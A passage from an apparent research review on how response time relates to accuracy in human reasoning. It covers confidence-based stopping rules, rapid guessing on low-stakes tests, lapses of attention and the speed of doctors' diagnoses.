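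The best evidence of a drop comes from wrong answers other than the tempting one. Jimenez and colleagues grouped the Danes by the kind of answer they gave most often. Those who mostly gave tempting answers took a median of 154 seconds for the whole test, and those who were mostly correct took 218. The remaining 12%, who did neither, took 274. The slowest group therefore did badly, although not by jumping to conclusions.

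Stupple and colleagues didn't plot accuracy against time, but they report how many answers of each kind they received, with the median and spread of the times. Assuming that the logarithms of the times follow a bell-shaped distribution, these figures give a rough estimate of accuracy at different speeds:

| Problem | Under 15 s | 15–30 s | 30–60 s | Over 60 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bat and ball | 15% | 22% | 43% | 75% |
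| Widgets | 30% | 27% | 31% | 40% |
| Lily pads | 40% | 43% | 44% | 36% |

Accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem rises steeply with response time and shows no sign of falling. Only the lily-pad problem has an inverted U, and it is shallow. Its slowest group contains fewer than 60 answers, so the drop of about 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It is more certain that the errors behind the drop were slow, because wrong answers other than 24 days were reliably slower than correct ones.

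Stupple and colleagues call the people who gave these slow wrong answers "cognitive wastrels", because they put in a lot of effort but lacked the skills or insight to reach the right answer. Each person solved each problem only once, so the data can't show whether the same person would have done better by stopping sooner. Stopping sooner seems unlikely to have helped someone who missed the point about doubling, because the answer that comes to mind most easily, 24 days, is also wrong.

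## How people decide to stop on word puzzles

Anyone working on a problem eventually has to decide that an answer is good enough to give, or that they won't find one. Rakefet Ackerman, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, has studied this decision with word puzzles. The solver sees three words and looks for a fourth that forms a compound word or common phrase with each of them. For PINE, CRAB and SAUCE, the answer is "apple" (pineapple, crab apple, apple sauce). "Cone" may come to mind first, but it fits only PINE.

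Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 30 of these puzzles to 44 students and tracked their confidence as they worked. A confidence scale appeared three seconds after each puzzle, and a new one appeared every 15 seconds. The scale ran from having no idea to being sure they had found the word. Students could type an answer at any time, and then rated their confidence in it from 0% to 100%. Half of the students could also press a "don't know" button.

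### Why final confidence falls with time

Suppose a student answers each puzzle on reaching 80% confidence. The student gets to 80% quickly on an easy puzzle and slowly on a hard one, but stops at about 80% on both. With a fixed stopping criterion, final confidence should be unrelated to response time. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* points out that a fixed criterion also gives the student no way to stop if confidence never reaches 80%.

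The students were much less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, even though their confidence generally rose while they worked on a puzzle. Ackerman explains both findings with the diminishing criterion model, in which people accept a lower level of confidence as time passes. They also have a time limit for each puzzle, and when they reach it, they either give their best answer or give up. The falling criterion resembles the falling bounds in the drift-diffusion model, with confidence in place of evidence.

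In an invented example, a student's criterion starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point per second, with a time limit of 60 seconds. If confidence starts at *s* and rises by *r* points per second, the student stops at

*t* = (90 − *s*) / (1 + *r*)

or at 60 seconds, whichever comes first. The last two columns compare this student with one who has a fixed criterion of 80% and no time limit.

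| Invented puzzle | First confidence | Rise per second | Falling criterion: stops at | Fixed criterion: stops at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 60% | 2 points | 10 s, 80% confident | 10 s, 80% confident |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 points | 40 s, 50% confident | 100 s, 80% confident |
| Hard | 10% | 0.2 points | 60 s, 22% confident | 350 s, 80% confident |

With the falling criterion, confidence rises on every puzzle, but slower answers end with lower confidence. The fixed criterion keeps final confidence the same across puzzles, but the hard puzzle then takes almost six minutes.

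In one group in Ackerman's data, students' first confidence ratings averaged 33% on the second-fastest quarter of their puzzles, and they kept working. On the slowest quarter, their confidence also averaged 33% when they gave their answers. Ackerman concludes that students later accepted a level of confidence that wasn't enough early on.

However, these averages come from different puzzles, and another stopping rule could produce them. People who are 33% confident after a few seconds may continue because the answer seems close, but stop at the same confidence after a minute because they are making no progress, without having lowered any criterion.

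Deeva and Vladimirov (2026), in *Availability of Help in Solving Compound Remote Associates Problems*, measured the decline in 40 Russian psychology students. The students first solved ten puzzles on which they could answer or say "don't know". For the answers they gave, the fitted line was

final confidence = 102.5 − 14.84 × ln(*t*)

with *t* in seconds. That is about 79% after 5 seconds, 58% after 20 and 42% after a minute. On 20 further puzzles, the students could also ask for a fourth clue word. Among answers given without it, the line was flatter, with confidence still at 57% after a minute. Accuracy was higher too, at 74% of these answers compared with 61% in the first part.

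Deeva and Vladimirov interpret the flatter line as a sign that people set a higher criterion when help is available. But the students asked for help on 36% of the puzzles, usually when their confidence was low. Many of the answers that would have lowered the line were therefore missing from it, which would flatten the line even if the criterion stayed the same. The part with help also always came second, after the students had practised.

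### Saying "don't know"

In Ackerman's 2013 experiment, one group of 22 students had a "don't know" button. If they were holding out for a fixed level of confidence, they should have used the button to withhold any answer below that level. Nineteen of them used it, but they still gave low-confidence answers after long thought, and their final confidence declined with time about as much as in the group without the button.

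Students who had a "don't know" button got 56.5% correct and those without it got 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the button were clearly faster, averaging 29.0 seconds against 41.6. Their "don't know" answers came after 56.9 seconds on average, so they mostly used the button to end a long search, not to skip a puzzle at first sight.

The button probably saved less time than these averages suggest, because the 29.0-second average seems to include only puzzles that students answered. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that students in a similar 2014 experiment said "don't know" to about a quarter of the puzzles. If the 2013 students did the same, they averaged about 36 seconds over all the puzzles. In the 2014 experiment, 55% of the answers students gave were correct, so they solved about 41% of all the puzzles. Letting people say "don't know" can raise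 the accuracy of the answers they give without helping them solve more problems.

Low-confidence answers are also weaker evidence for a falling criterion if wrong answers carry no penalty. Ackerman describes no penalty in the 2013 experiment, so a student with a 33% chance of being right had a good reason to answer at any time. The 2026 study, which covers 596 people in two new experiments and a reanalysis of a third, penalized mistakes. In most groups, a correct answer gained two points or pence, a wrong one lost two, and opting out had no penalty.

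The new experiments used multiple-choice analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?", and the reanalysed one used general knowledge questions with numerical answers. Everyone gave an answer and a confidence rating first. Except in the control groups, they then chose whether to submit the answer or withhold it. Ackerman could therefore check the accuracy of answers that people would normally have kept to themselves:

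| Task and conditions | Answers withheld | Submitted answers | Withheld answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hebrew analogies, students | 13% | 74% correct, 30.1 s | 30% correct, 32.1 s |
| English analogies, "don't know" | 13% | 74% correct, 11.9 s | 34% correct, 17.3 s |
| English analogies, "skip" | 15% | 77% correct, 13.1 s | 37% correct, 19.6 s |
| English analogies, "don't know", new sample | 12% | 74% correct, 13.3 s | 48% correct, 19.7 s |
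| English analogies, bonus for speed | 12% | 70% correct, 10.5 s | 38% correct, 16.4 s |
| English analogies, losses only | 23% | 74% correct, 13.9 s | 41% correct, 20.5 s |
| General knowledge, "don't know" | 41% | 65% correct, 20.1 s | 27% correct, 16.8 s |

When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one earns, submitting an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In every group, the withheld answers had less than a 50% chance, so people were right on average to withhold them. They were worse at exploiting the "losses only" condition, in which they started with the full bonus and lost some of it for each wrong answer. Withholding every answer would have guaranteed the full bonus, but only one person in 63 did so.

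On the English analogies, the answers people withheld took five to seven seconds longer than the ones they submitted and were much less accurate. Forcing people to answer would therefore add many errors at the slow end of a curve of accuracy against response time. On the general knowledge questions, withheld answers were, if anything, a little quicker, perhaps because people can often tell at once that they don't know a fact. Forcing people to answer these would add errors among the quicker responses too. So the shape of the curve depends partly on whether the test lets people decline to answer.

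### A third stopping rule

In the original model, people opt out only when they reach the longest time they are willing to spend. In Ackerman's 2026 data, many people gave up well before that limit. Ackerman therefore adds a third stopping rule: people also opt out if their confidence is below a certain level at any point. They submit an answer if their confidence is high enough, and otherwise keep thinking until the time limit.

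Unlike the criterion for submitting, this lower one doesn't seem to change with time. Ackerman considered two ways it might. People who have already spent a long time on a problem may be reluctant to waste the effort, and so opt out only if their confidence is very low. Or they may lose patience with slow progress, and opt out at a level of confidence that would have kept them going earlier. Neither pattern appeared. On the analogies, time and confidence had a clear negative correlation for submitted answers (−0.29 to −0.46 across the groups that could opt out), but for withheld answers the correlation was close to zero in every group.

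The evidence that the criterion stays level is less secure than the number of participants suggests. Each person withheld answers to only about four analogies on average, too few to show whether that person's criterion changed. Even with the experiments combined, Ackerman could rule out only average correlations stronger than about 0.30, positive or negative.

The average confidence of withheld answers, which ranged from 30% to 47% across the groups, also understates people's criterion for submitting. Someone who withholds every answer below 50% will have an average well under 50%. People answered before deciding whether to submit, so the recorded times measure when they stopped thinking, which may not be when they decided to give up.

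One group in the 2026 study received a bonus for submitting more than four correct answers a minute. They averaged 11.0 seconds per analogy with 66% overall accuracy, compared with 13.9 seconds and 70% for people without the bonus. Ackerman concludes that the bonus group worked faster without losing accuracy. The accuracy gap could be due to chance, but with groups of this size the data are also compatible with a true loss of about 9 percentage points. The result is a reason to think that people waste some time by default, but it doesn't establish that hurrying left accuracy unchanged.

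### When a wrong answer feels right

All these rules depend on confidence, and a person can be confident and wrong. In a second experiment in 2013, Ackerman gave 40 students twelve problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Ackerman's 2013 supplement to *The Diminishing Criterion Model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* lists a similar set. In one of the listed problems, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 30-metre hole each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The main temptation is to divide 30 by the net gain of 1 metre and answer 30 days. But the frog is at 27 metres after 27 nights, so it climbs out on day 28.

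Only six of the 20 students who could answer "don't know" to the misleading problems ever did. They had little reason to, since they were more confident than the students who solved word puzzles, although only 47.2% of their answers were correct. Students without that option got 43.9% right and took about as long to answer. As with the word puzzles, confidence rose while students worked on a problem but was lower for slow answers than for quick ones.

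Under this model, people can therefore make errors in both very fast and very slow answers. A tempting answer held with high confidence meets the criterion at once, even if it is wrong. When no answer seems right, the person keeps working until the criterion has fallen low enough for a doubtful answer to meet it. A test that mixed both kinds of problem could produce an inverted U in accuracy across response times, even if confidence fell steadily. Ackerman's experiments don't test this directly, because their plots show confidence, not accuracy, against response time.

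Confidence can't replace accuracy in such a plot. Ackerman describes earlier experiments, one of them with Zalmanov, in which people were more confident in their quick answers even when those answers were no more likely to be right.

### Slowness as a sign of difficulty

That finding fits a rival explanation, which psychologists call fluency. On this account, people treat the ease of finding an answer as a clue to its quality, so the longer an answer takes, the less sure of it they feel. The delay itself reduces their confidence, and they needn't lower their criterion.

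If people lower their criterion, slow answers should be less accurate than quick ones, as long as confidence is a reasonable guide to being right. But if the delay alone makes people doubt themselves, slow answers could be just as accurate.

Students' confidence ratings during the puzzles are evidence against the simplest version of the fluency account. If delay by itself lowered confidence, the ratings should have fallen over time, but they generally rose. A milder version is still possible, in which progress on the puzzle raises confidence by more than delay lowers it. Ackerman accepts that fluency may also affect final confidence.

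Changing the stakes also tests whether people base their confidence only on time spent. If they do, 30 seconds of work should leave them equally confident whether or not the puzzle matters. Ackerman's *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014) reports five experiments in which low incentives and time pressure both made people compromise more as they spent longer on a problem. Deeva and Vladimirov report in their summary that students accepted lower confidence on puzzles labelled less important, and that their criterion fell faster under a time limit. This is consistent with people adjusting their criterion to the situation. The fluency account could explain the effect of time pressure if 30 seconds feels slower when time is short, but that doesn't explain the effect of importance.

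The two accounts also differ on what happens at very low confidence. If people judge their chances by the time spent, the items they feel worst about should have taken the longest. If they have a time limit, hopeless and doubtful items should take about equally long, because people reach the limit on both. In *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items*, Undorf and Ackerman (2017) tested this with students who memorised word pairs and estimated their chance of recalling each one.

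When a pair was worth one point, students spent 4.7 seconds on pairs they rated at 20% confidence or below and 5.2 seconds on those they rated from 21% to 40%. When a pair was worth five points, these times rose to 6.1 and 6.9 seconds. The differences between the two confidence levels were too small to be reliable, as we would expect if students stopped at a time limit. The higher reward seems to have raised that limit.

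Undorf and Ackerman used the same data to test the idea that people stop when they feel they are making too little progress. If so, they should abandon the hardest pairs especially quickly, unless they are highly motivated. But the curve had much the same shape at both levels of reward, and again when some students received instructions and prizes for mastering every pair. This weakens the alternative explanation of the 33% comparison, although memorising a word pair is a different task from searching for a missing word. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov also found the curved relation in problem solving, and a similar one in real web searches when they used agreement between people instead of confidence.

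Neither account easily explains the results for the general knowledge questions in the 2026 study. People were no less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, and the group that had to submit every answer was slightly more confident in the slow ones. If slowness always made people doubt their answers, confidence should have fallen. Ackerman fits the result into the model by assuming that the criterion stays level on this task, but has no established explanation of why it should fall on analogies and stay level on general knowledge. The model describes these patterns better than it explains them until someone can predict which tasks will have a falling criterion.

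### Worse late answers from useful thinking

*Intuitive Insight* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026) provides the best evidence on accuracy itself, using the same kind of word puzzle. In a preliminary test, people solved 24 puzzles at their own pace and got 62.5% right. Correct answers took 13.5 seconds on average, while all answers together took 22.6, so wrong answers must have taken roughly 38 seconds, almost three times as long. Accuracy therefore declined with time, and these averages show no sign of the fast errors needed for an inverted U.

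But more thinking helped. The main experiments, with 100 people in each, used the same two-answer method as Bago and De Neys's bat-and-ball studies. People gave a first answer within 8 or 6 seconds while distracted by a memory task, then answered again with more time and no memory task. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 65.2% between the two answers in the first experiment, and from 49.8% to 66.7% in the second. Some of the gain may come from removing the memory task rather than from the extra time.

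The two results fit together because harder puzzles took much longer. The correlation between a puzzle's final accuracy and the time people spent on their final answer was about −0.9. People also depended most on further thought when a puzzle was hard. Across all puzzles, more than 70% of the correct final answers were already correct at the first attempt, compared with only about a third on the hardest tenth of the puzzles. Even with further thought, fewer than one in five final answers to these hardest puzzles were right.

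If people required the same confidence before every answer, and their confidence was accurate, they would take longer on hard puzzles but be right just as often, so difficulty alone wouldn't make late answers worse. If they instead require less confidence as time passes, they take longer on hard puzzles and also get more of them wrong.

The student in the invented example stops at 10, 40 and 60 seconds with 80%, 50% and 22% confidence. If those figures match the student's real chances of being right, accuracy falls steeply with response time and averages 51%. If a teacher responded by making the student stop after 10 seconds on every puzzle, the chances would become 80%, 35% and 12%, and the average would drop to 42%. The extra time therefore improved the slower answers, even though they were still the least accurate.

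Stopping early could still raise the student's total score on a test with many puzzles and little time. The last 50 seconds on the hard puzzle add only 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it. In that time, the student could answer five more easy puzzles and expect to get four right.

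## Rapid guesses and stalled answers in low-stakes tests

Many school assessments don't count for the student. On these low-stakes tests, some students answer at least a few questions very quickly, without working on them, while others get stuck and spend minutes on one question.

The fastest answers include rapid guesses, like those of the medical school applicants who clicked through their practice tests. Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, assume that a student's ability doesn't affect whether a rapid guess is right. They cite evidence that guessers choose an option more for its position than for its content, so their accuracy on a four-option question may not be exactly one in four.

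### Setting a time threshold

Researchers usually count an answer as a rapid guess if it took less time than a set threshold. The simplest choice is about three seconds for every item, a rule of thumb described in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*. Deribo and colleagues instead used 10% of each item's average time, capped at 10 seconds, so an item that takes 40 seconds on average has a threshold of 4 seconds. In their test of computer skills, the thresholds ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds, with a median of 3.0.

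Other methods use the data to identify guesses. If some students guess and others work, the distribution of response times may have two humps, and the threshold goes in the dip between them. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026), a study of a grammar practice app, found the first dip at 1.04 seconds and discarded 5,662 multiple-choice answers that were faster. Another method sets the threshold at the time when accuracy rises above chance. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* tried this on 11 items and found no useful threshold, because on most of them even quite quick answers were right fairly often.

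The accuracy-based method is a poor choice for studying the shape of the curve of accuracy against response time. It removes fast answers because they are no better than chance, which automatically raises the average accuracy of the fast answers that remain.

No response-time threshold separates guesses from real attempts perfectly, since some guessers hesitate and some able students answer easy items at once. A low threshold discards little real work but leaves some guesses in the data. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* reports simulations in which even the thresholds with the fewest errors overall erred by leaving guesses in.

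### What guesses do to the curve

The invented figures below show 1,000 answers to a four-option item. A hundred are guesses, and 25% of those are right. The other 900 come from students who worked on the item, who get 70% right unless they take more than a minute.

| Response time | Guesses | Worked answers | Correct, all answers | Correct, answers under 5 s removed | Correct, all guesses removed |
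|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 5 s | 80 | 0 | 25% | – | – |
| 5–15 s | 20 | 80 | 61% | 61% | 70% |
| 15–60 s | 0 | 620 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Over 60 s | 0 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With all answers included, accuracy follows an inverted U as response time increases. Excluding answers faster than 5 seconds removes most of the rise, and the 20 slower guesses cause the rest. Without any guesses, accuracy is flat and then falls. The drop among the slowest answers is the same in all three columns, so it needs a separate explanation.

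Deribo and colleagues found a similar effect in real data, although their curve relates ability to speed across students. Whole universities were randomly assigned to supervised group testing or to testing at home. Fewer than 1% of supervised students made any rapid guesses, compared with about 7% at home. Among supervised students who took the test early in the session, those of middling ability were the slowest. The same curve was three times as strong at home (a coefficient of −0.195 against −0.065).

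When Deribo and colleagues removed the guesses from the early home group, a straight line fitted best, with more able students working more slowly. The curvature shrank to −0.053 when they counted the guesses as wrong but ignored how long they took. So most of the curvature came from the 5.5% of these students who had guessed at least once. But among students who took the test later in the session, removing the guesses only reduced the curvature from −0.144 to −0.114. Either the threshold missed many guesses or something else also contributed to the curvature.

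The amount of guessing varies widely between tests. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, nearly 16% of eighth-grade boys guess on at least a tenth of a common American reading test. The OECD's *Item Characteristics and Test-Taker Disengagement in PISA* (2023) analysed almost 500,000 students who took an international reading test and found that they guessed rapidly mainly on simple multiple-choice questions and on long, complex texts.

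### Time on 17 screens in TIMSS 2019

Rapid guessing seems to be rare in the mathematics test of the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compares school students across countries. *Examination of response time effort in TIMSS 2019* found that fewer than 1% of the students in its samples from Singapore and Türkiye guessed on more than a fifth of the items, though students were more likely to guess on harder reasoning items.

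The 2019 round also included problem-solving tasks, in which students worked through a story on a computer and answered by typing numbers, drawing lines or dragging objects. *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* (Tan and Bulut, 2025) analysed the mathematics tasks, taken by 13,829 fourth-graders from 30 countries. The computer recorded the time students spent on each of 17 screens, which held 29 questions in total. Average times per screen ranged from 35 to 191 seconds.

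Tan and Bulut compared each student's time on each screen with other students' times, then used these relative times to predict the student's score on the whole set of tasks. On some screens, slower students tended to have higher total scores, and on others they tended to have lower ones, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.44. A student's average relative time accounted for 10% of the variation in scores. The pattern of times (which screens the student was relatively slow or fast on) accounted for 34%, and the two together accounted for 40%. The pattern has an advantage over the average because the model can give each screen its own weight, but the result held when Tan and Bulut estimated the weights from half of the students and tested them on the other half.

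Lower-scoring students tended to spend more time on the early screens and less on the later ones, while higher-scoring students did the reverse. The tasks had a time limit, so students who got stuck early may have had to rush at the end. Every group spent the most time on Screen 10, and the lowest-scoring group stayed there longest. On most of the other middle screens, students with mid-range scores were the slowest. This fits Lyu and Bolt's finding that people take longest when they have about an even chance of success.

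The long times on Screen 10 suggest that the weakest students got stuck there, but the study doesn't show what they were doing. It also relates the time on each screen to the total score, not to whether the student answered that screen correctly, so it can't show whether accuracy follows an inverted U. Tan and Bulut left out the quarter of students with missing times, which were most common on the last screens, so students who ran out of time or gave up are probably underrepresented.

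### Why an answer can be slow and wrong

Suppose a student spends three minutes on a question that takes most people one minute, and gets it wrong. The problem may have been hard for this student, who was still making progress. The student may have had a lapse in attention. They may have run out of ideas and kept retrying an approach that wasn't working. Or they may have given up and guessed, in which case the three minutes mostly measure the work before the guess. Several of these can happen during one answer, as when a student runs out of ideas, starts daydreaming and then guesses.

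Careful work can also fail because the problem demands too much at once. Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019), in *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information*, give the example of weaker readers, who have to work at recognising words that skilled readers recognise automatically. This takes time and uses working memory. They still answer correctly on an easy text, only more slowly, but a hard text overloads their working memory, and their answers are both slow and wrong.

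More time could help a student who is still making progress, but a student who is stuck may need a hint, and one whose attention has wandered may need only a reminder.

### A model of fading progress

Much and Mutak (2026), in *Disengage When Returns Diminish*, propose a model in which people stop when their progress becomes too slow. They object to earlier models in which people quit at a time that has nothing to do with how the work is going. In their model, a student's information about the solution after time *t* is

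information = *μ* × (1 − exp(−*αt*))

Here *μ* is the most the student could ever work out, and *α* is the pace at which they approach that ceiling. The student solves the item when the information reaches 10, an arbitrary number that sets the scale. Progress is fastest at the start, and its rate at time *t* is

rate = *α* × *μ* × exp(−*αt*)

The student quits when this rate falls below a critical level, *c*, and the answer counts as wrong. The information has by then reached *μ* − *c*/*α*, so the student solves the item only if this value is at least 10. An impatient or slow student may therefore quit before reaching 10 even if the ceiling is above 10.

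Four invented students show what can happen:

| Student | Ceiling *μ* | Pace *α* | Critical rate *c* | Would solve at | Would quit at | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Typical | 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | right at 3.6 |
| Impatient | 12 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | wrong at 1.4 |
| Slow | 12 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 10.0 | wrong at 10.0 |
| Lacks knowledge | 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | never | 4.8 | wrong at 4.8 |

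The impatient student answers quickly and is wrong, the typical student takes longer and is right, and the slow student takes longest and is wrong. In a class of such students, accuracy would rise and then fall with response time, forming an inverted U. If students differed only in patience, wrong answers would be faster than correct ones and accuracy would rise with time, but differences in pace can make accuracy fall with time instead.

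Both students stopped because their progress had faded. The slow student would have solved the item with 1.9 more units of time, but the student who lacks knowledge would never have solved it. So even if the model is right, we can't tell from a late wrong answer whether more time would have helped.

Much and Mutak fitted the model to two data sets. In the first, 235 players at a chess tournament had 30 seconds to choose the best move in each of ten endgame positions. Plotted against response time, accuracy rose and then fell on five positions, fell on three and stayed roughly level on two. The model reproduced these patterns well, but it has six adjustable numbers for each position, which makes a good fit easier.

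It didn't reproduce a cluster of mostly wrong answers just before the deadline. The cluster was largest on three positions, two of which had inverted Us. On those two, the deadline may contribute as much as fading progress to the drop in accuracy among slow answers.

The second data set came from 555 adults who solved 17 matrix puzzles online with nothing at stake. Accuracy rose with response time on most puzzles and followed an inverted U on only three. On one puzzle, correct answers took 102 seconds on average and wrong ones took 61. The model fitted three puzzles poorly because accuracy jumped at a certain response time instead of rising gradually, but it tracked disengagement well. Its estimate of the share of people who quit before starting rose from almost zero on the first puzzles to about 6% on the last two, in line with estimates from time thresholds.

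These data contain little evidence about lapses, because Much and Mutak first removed unusually long times as probable distractions. According to the fitted model, nearly everyone could have solved every puzzle with enough time and persistence, including one that only 23% solved. This is hard to accept because the model assumes that information always builds towards the right answer. It leaves out wrong approaches, changes of strategy and lucky guesses after giving up.

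### Lapses and a person's slowest responses

Laboratory tasks provide more direct evidence on lapses. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* traces the idea of lapses to Bills, who noticed that people doing monotonous mental work occasionally took more than twice their average time to respond. He called these delays "blocks" and thought they gave the mind a short rest.

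Slow errors may have a similar cause. De Boeck and Jeon describe an experiment by Novikov and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they told sounds apart. Wrong answers were slower than correct ones on average. The recordings roughly fitted the idea that fast errors are premature responses, while slow ones come from lapses of attention or from uncertainty. Uncertainty is very different from inattention, since an uncertain person may be concentrating hard.

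Lapses of attention are common in dull tasks. In *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, 26 people did a repetitive task and reported their thoughts whenever the researchers interrupted them. They said they were focused only about 48% of the time. But slowness alone is weak evidence of a lapse. *In pursuit of off-task thought* found the least mind-wandering in the condition with the slowest responses and the most errors, presumably because that condition demanded the most attention.

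The "worst performance rule" is the finding that people's slowest responses are more closely related to their intelligence test scores than their fastest responses are. Coyle (2017), in *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)*, credits Larson and Alderton with the discovery. They sorted each person's response times from fastest to slowest, and the correlation with intelligence grew steadily stronger towards the slow end.

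Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*, report the results of a meta-analysis by Schubert, which covered 23 data sets and 3,767 people. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores respond faster:

| Responses | Correlation with intelligence | 95% interval | Variation in common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fastest | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.08 | 3% |
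| Average | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 | 8% |
| Slowest | −0.33 | −0.41 to −0.24 | 11% |

Lapses of attention could explain this. Someone whose attention often wanders will still be focused on some trials, so their fastest responses will be nearly normal but their slowest will be very slow. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*, with 85 adults who classified digits by rules that kept changing. They measured lapses by asking people about their thoughts, checking how regularly they tapped to a beat, and recording their brain activity. Together these measures accounted for the worst performance rule, though most had small effects on their own. A reanalysis of a much larger data set gave the same result.

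Researchers disagree about the pattern and its cause. Most of the change in the table is between the fastest and the average responses, so Schubert proposed calling the pattern the "not-best performance rule". Welhaf and colleagues reanalysed data from about 500 American students and found that working memory capacity was related about equally to average and slowest responses. Only the tendency to report mind-wandering was more closely related to the slowest responses than to the average ones.

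The worst performance rule may also be partly a general property of sorted numbers. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports that when researchers sort each person's yearly incomes, the highest ones correlate most strongly with intelligence, and also with height. Lapses of attention can't explain a correlation between height and income. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* examines another explanation. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a low drift rate takes in evidence slowly, which lengthens their slowest responses much more than their fastest, even if their attention never wanders.

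The rule is also weak evidence about slow errors. Welhaf and colleagues, for example, analysed only correct responses, so none of the slow responses they analysed were errors. The time scale also differs from that of reasoning problems. In Löffler and colleagues' task, each digit disappeared after three seconds without a response, whereas a student working on a reasoning problem can lose concentration for half a minute and still solve it.

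### Telling slow answers apart

Residual response time can show that an answer was unusually slow for that person on that problem, but not why. Rapid guesses can also distort this measure. A student who guesses on half the problems in 3 seconds each and spends 60 seconds on each of the others averages 31.5 seconds, so all the serious answers will look slow.

Other measurements could help to separate the causes. The table lists the signs one might expect.

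| Cause of the delay | Log of actions | Eye movements | Student's report when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, still progressing | new steps | moving between relevant parts | on task |
| Lapse | a long gap | away from the problem, or fixed on one spot | thinking of something else |
| Exhausted line of attack | the same steps repeated | returning to the same parts | on task but stuck |
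| Giving up with a guess | an answer with no steps leading to it | little comparison of the options | guessing |

None of these signs is conclusive. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) notes that a long time with few actions may mean careful planning or hesitation, while many actions suggest active exploration. It also describes an international survey of adult skills in which success rose with the number of actions up to a point, then fell. People who did very little were often disengaged, and those who did a great deal may have been distracted or lost. Asking students about their thoughts is more direct, but it interrupts their work and may refocus those whose attention had wandered.

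Combining several measures may not settle the matter either. The OECD's *Developing Measures of Engagement in PISA* (2022) compared signs of disengagement in an international school test and found that most agreed poorly with one another.

There is still only indirect evidence that reasoning itself breaks down during very slow answers. A stronger test would be to detect when a student has stopped making progress, then randomly assign the student to continue, take a short break, receive a hint or answer at once. If continuing worked as well as a hint, the student probably just needed more time. If only the hint helped, the student's original approach probably couldn't take them any further.

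## Doctors diagnosing written cases

Researchers have recorded how long doctors choose to take over a diagnosis, and have also randomly assigned doctors to work faster or slower. The doctors usually read a written case, which gives a patient's complaint, history and test results, and then name the most likely diagnosis. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) includes the case of a 32-year-old woman who wakes up too weak to walk. She has lost weight despite eating normally, feels hot all the time, and her hands tremble slightly. The correct diagnosis is an overactive thyroid, and doctors who answered "myopathy", or muscle disease, got half marks.

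### Quick diagnoses are more often right

For *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases of varying difficulty to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a national qualifying exam. Faster diagnoses were more accurate. The correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.54, so time accounted for about 29% of the variation in accuracy. The relationship was also negative for 23 of the 25 individual cases.

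Differences in knowledge between the graduates might explain the results for single cases, though differences in difficulty between cases can't. The overall relation remained when Sherbino and colleagues adjusted for exam scores, but those scores measure general knowledge, not familiarity with a particular disease. On 19 of the 25 cases, the graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. A doctor who has seen several patients with an overactive thyroid may recognise the next one quickly and correctly because of that experience, which a less experienced doctor wouldn't gain by hurrying.

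*Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary on this research, argues that a diagnosis is easier and more accurate when the patient's symptoms are characteristic of the disease. It also warns that speed alone doesn't show whether a doctor was thinking intuitively or deliberately, since a doctor who takes a minute over a case has time for both.

In 2021, researchers in the Netherlands and the United States compared how long each doctor took on correct and wrong diagnoses, so that differences between doctors didn't affect the comparison. The 117 participants were residents, meaning doctors in specialist training. The researchers had hoped to induce availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. Residents first judged six cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, then diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause.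 Residents who had seen the earlier case were not reliably more likely to repeat its diagnosis than those who hadn't, so the researchers analysed all the errors together. After adjusting for case length, they found that correct diagnoses were about 14 seconds faster than wrong ones, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24 seconds.

Each resident may still have found some cases harder than others. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the gap, because they found that residents judged their own performance poorly. Residents' average confidence had almost no relation to their average accuracy. But that result compares residents with one another. Individual residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, and they rated the cases they got right as less complex. This suggests they could tell to some extent which cases were hard for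 them, so personal difficulty remains a plausible explanation for their slow errors.

### Telling doctors to hurry or to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, told 96 Canadian residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. Both groups diagnosed 20 cases. The thorough group took longer per case (89 seconds compared with 69) but was about as accurate, getting 45.0% right compared with 44.5% for the quick group.

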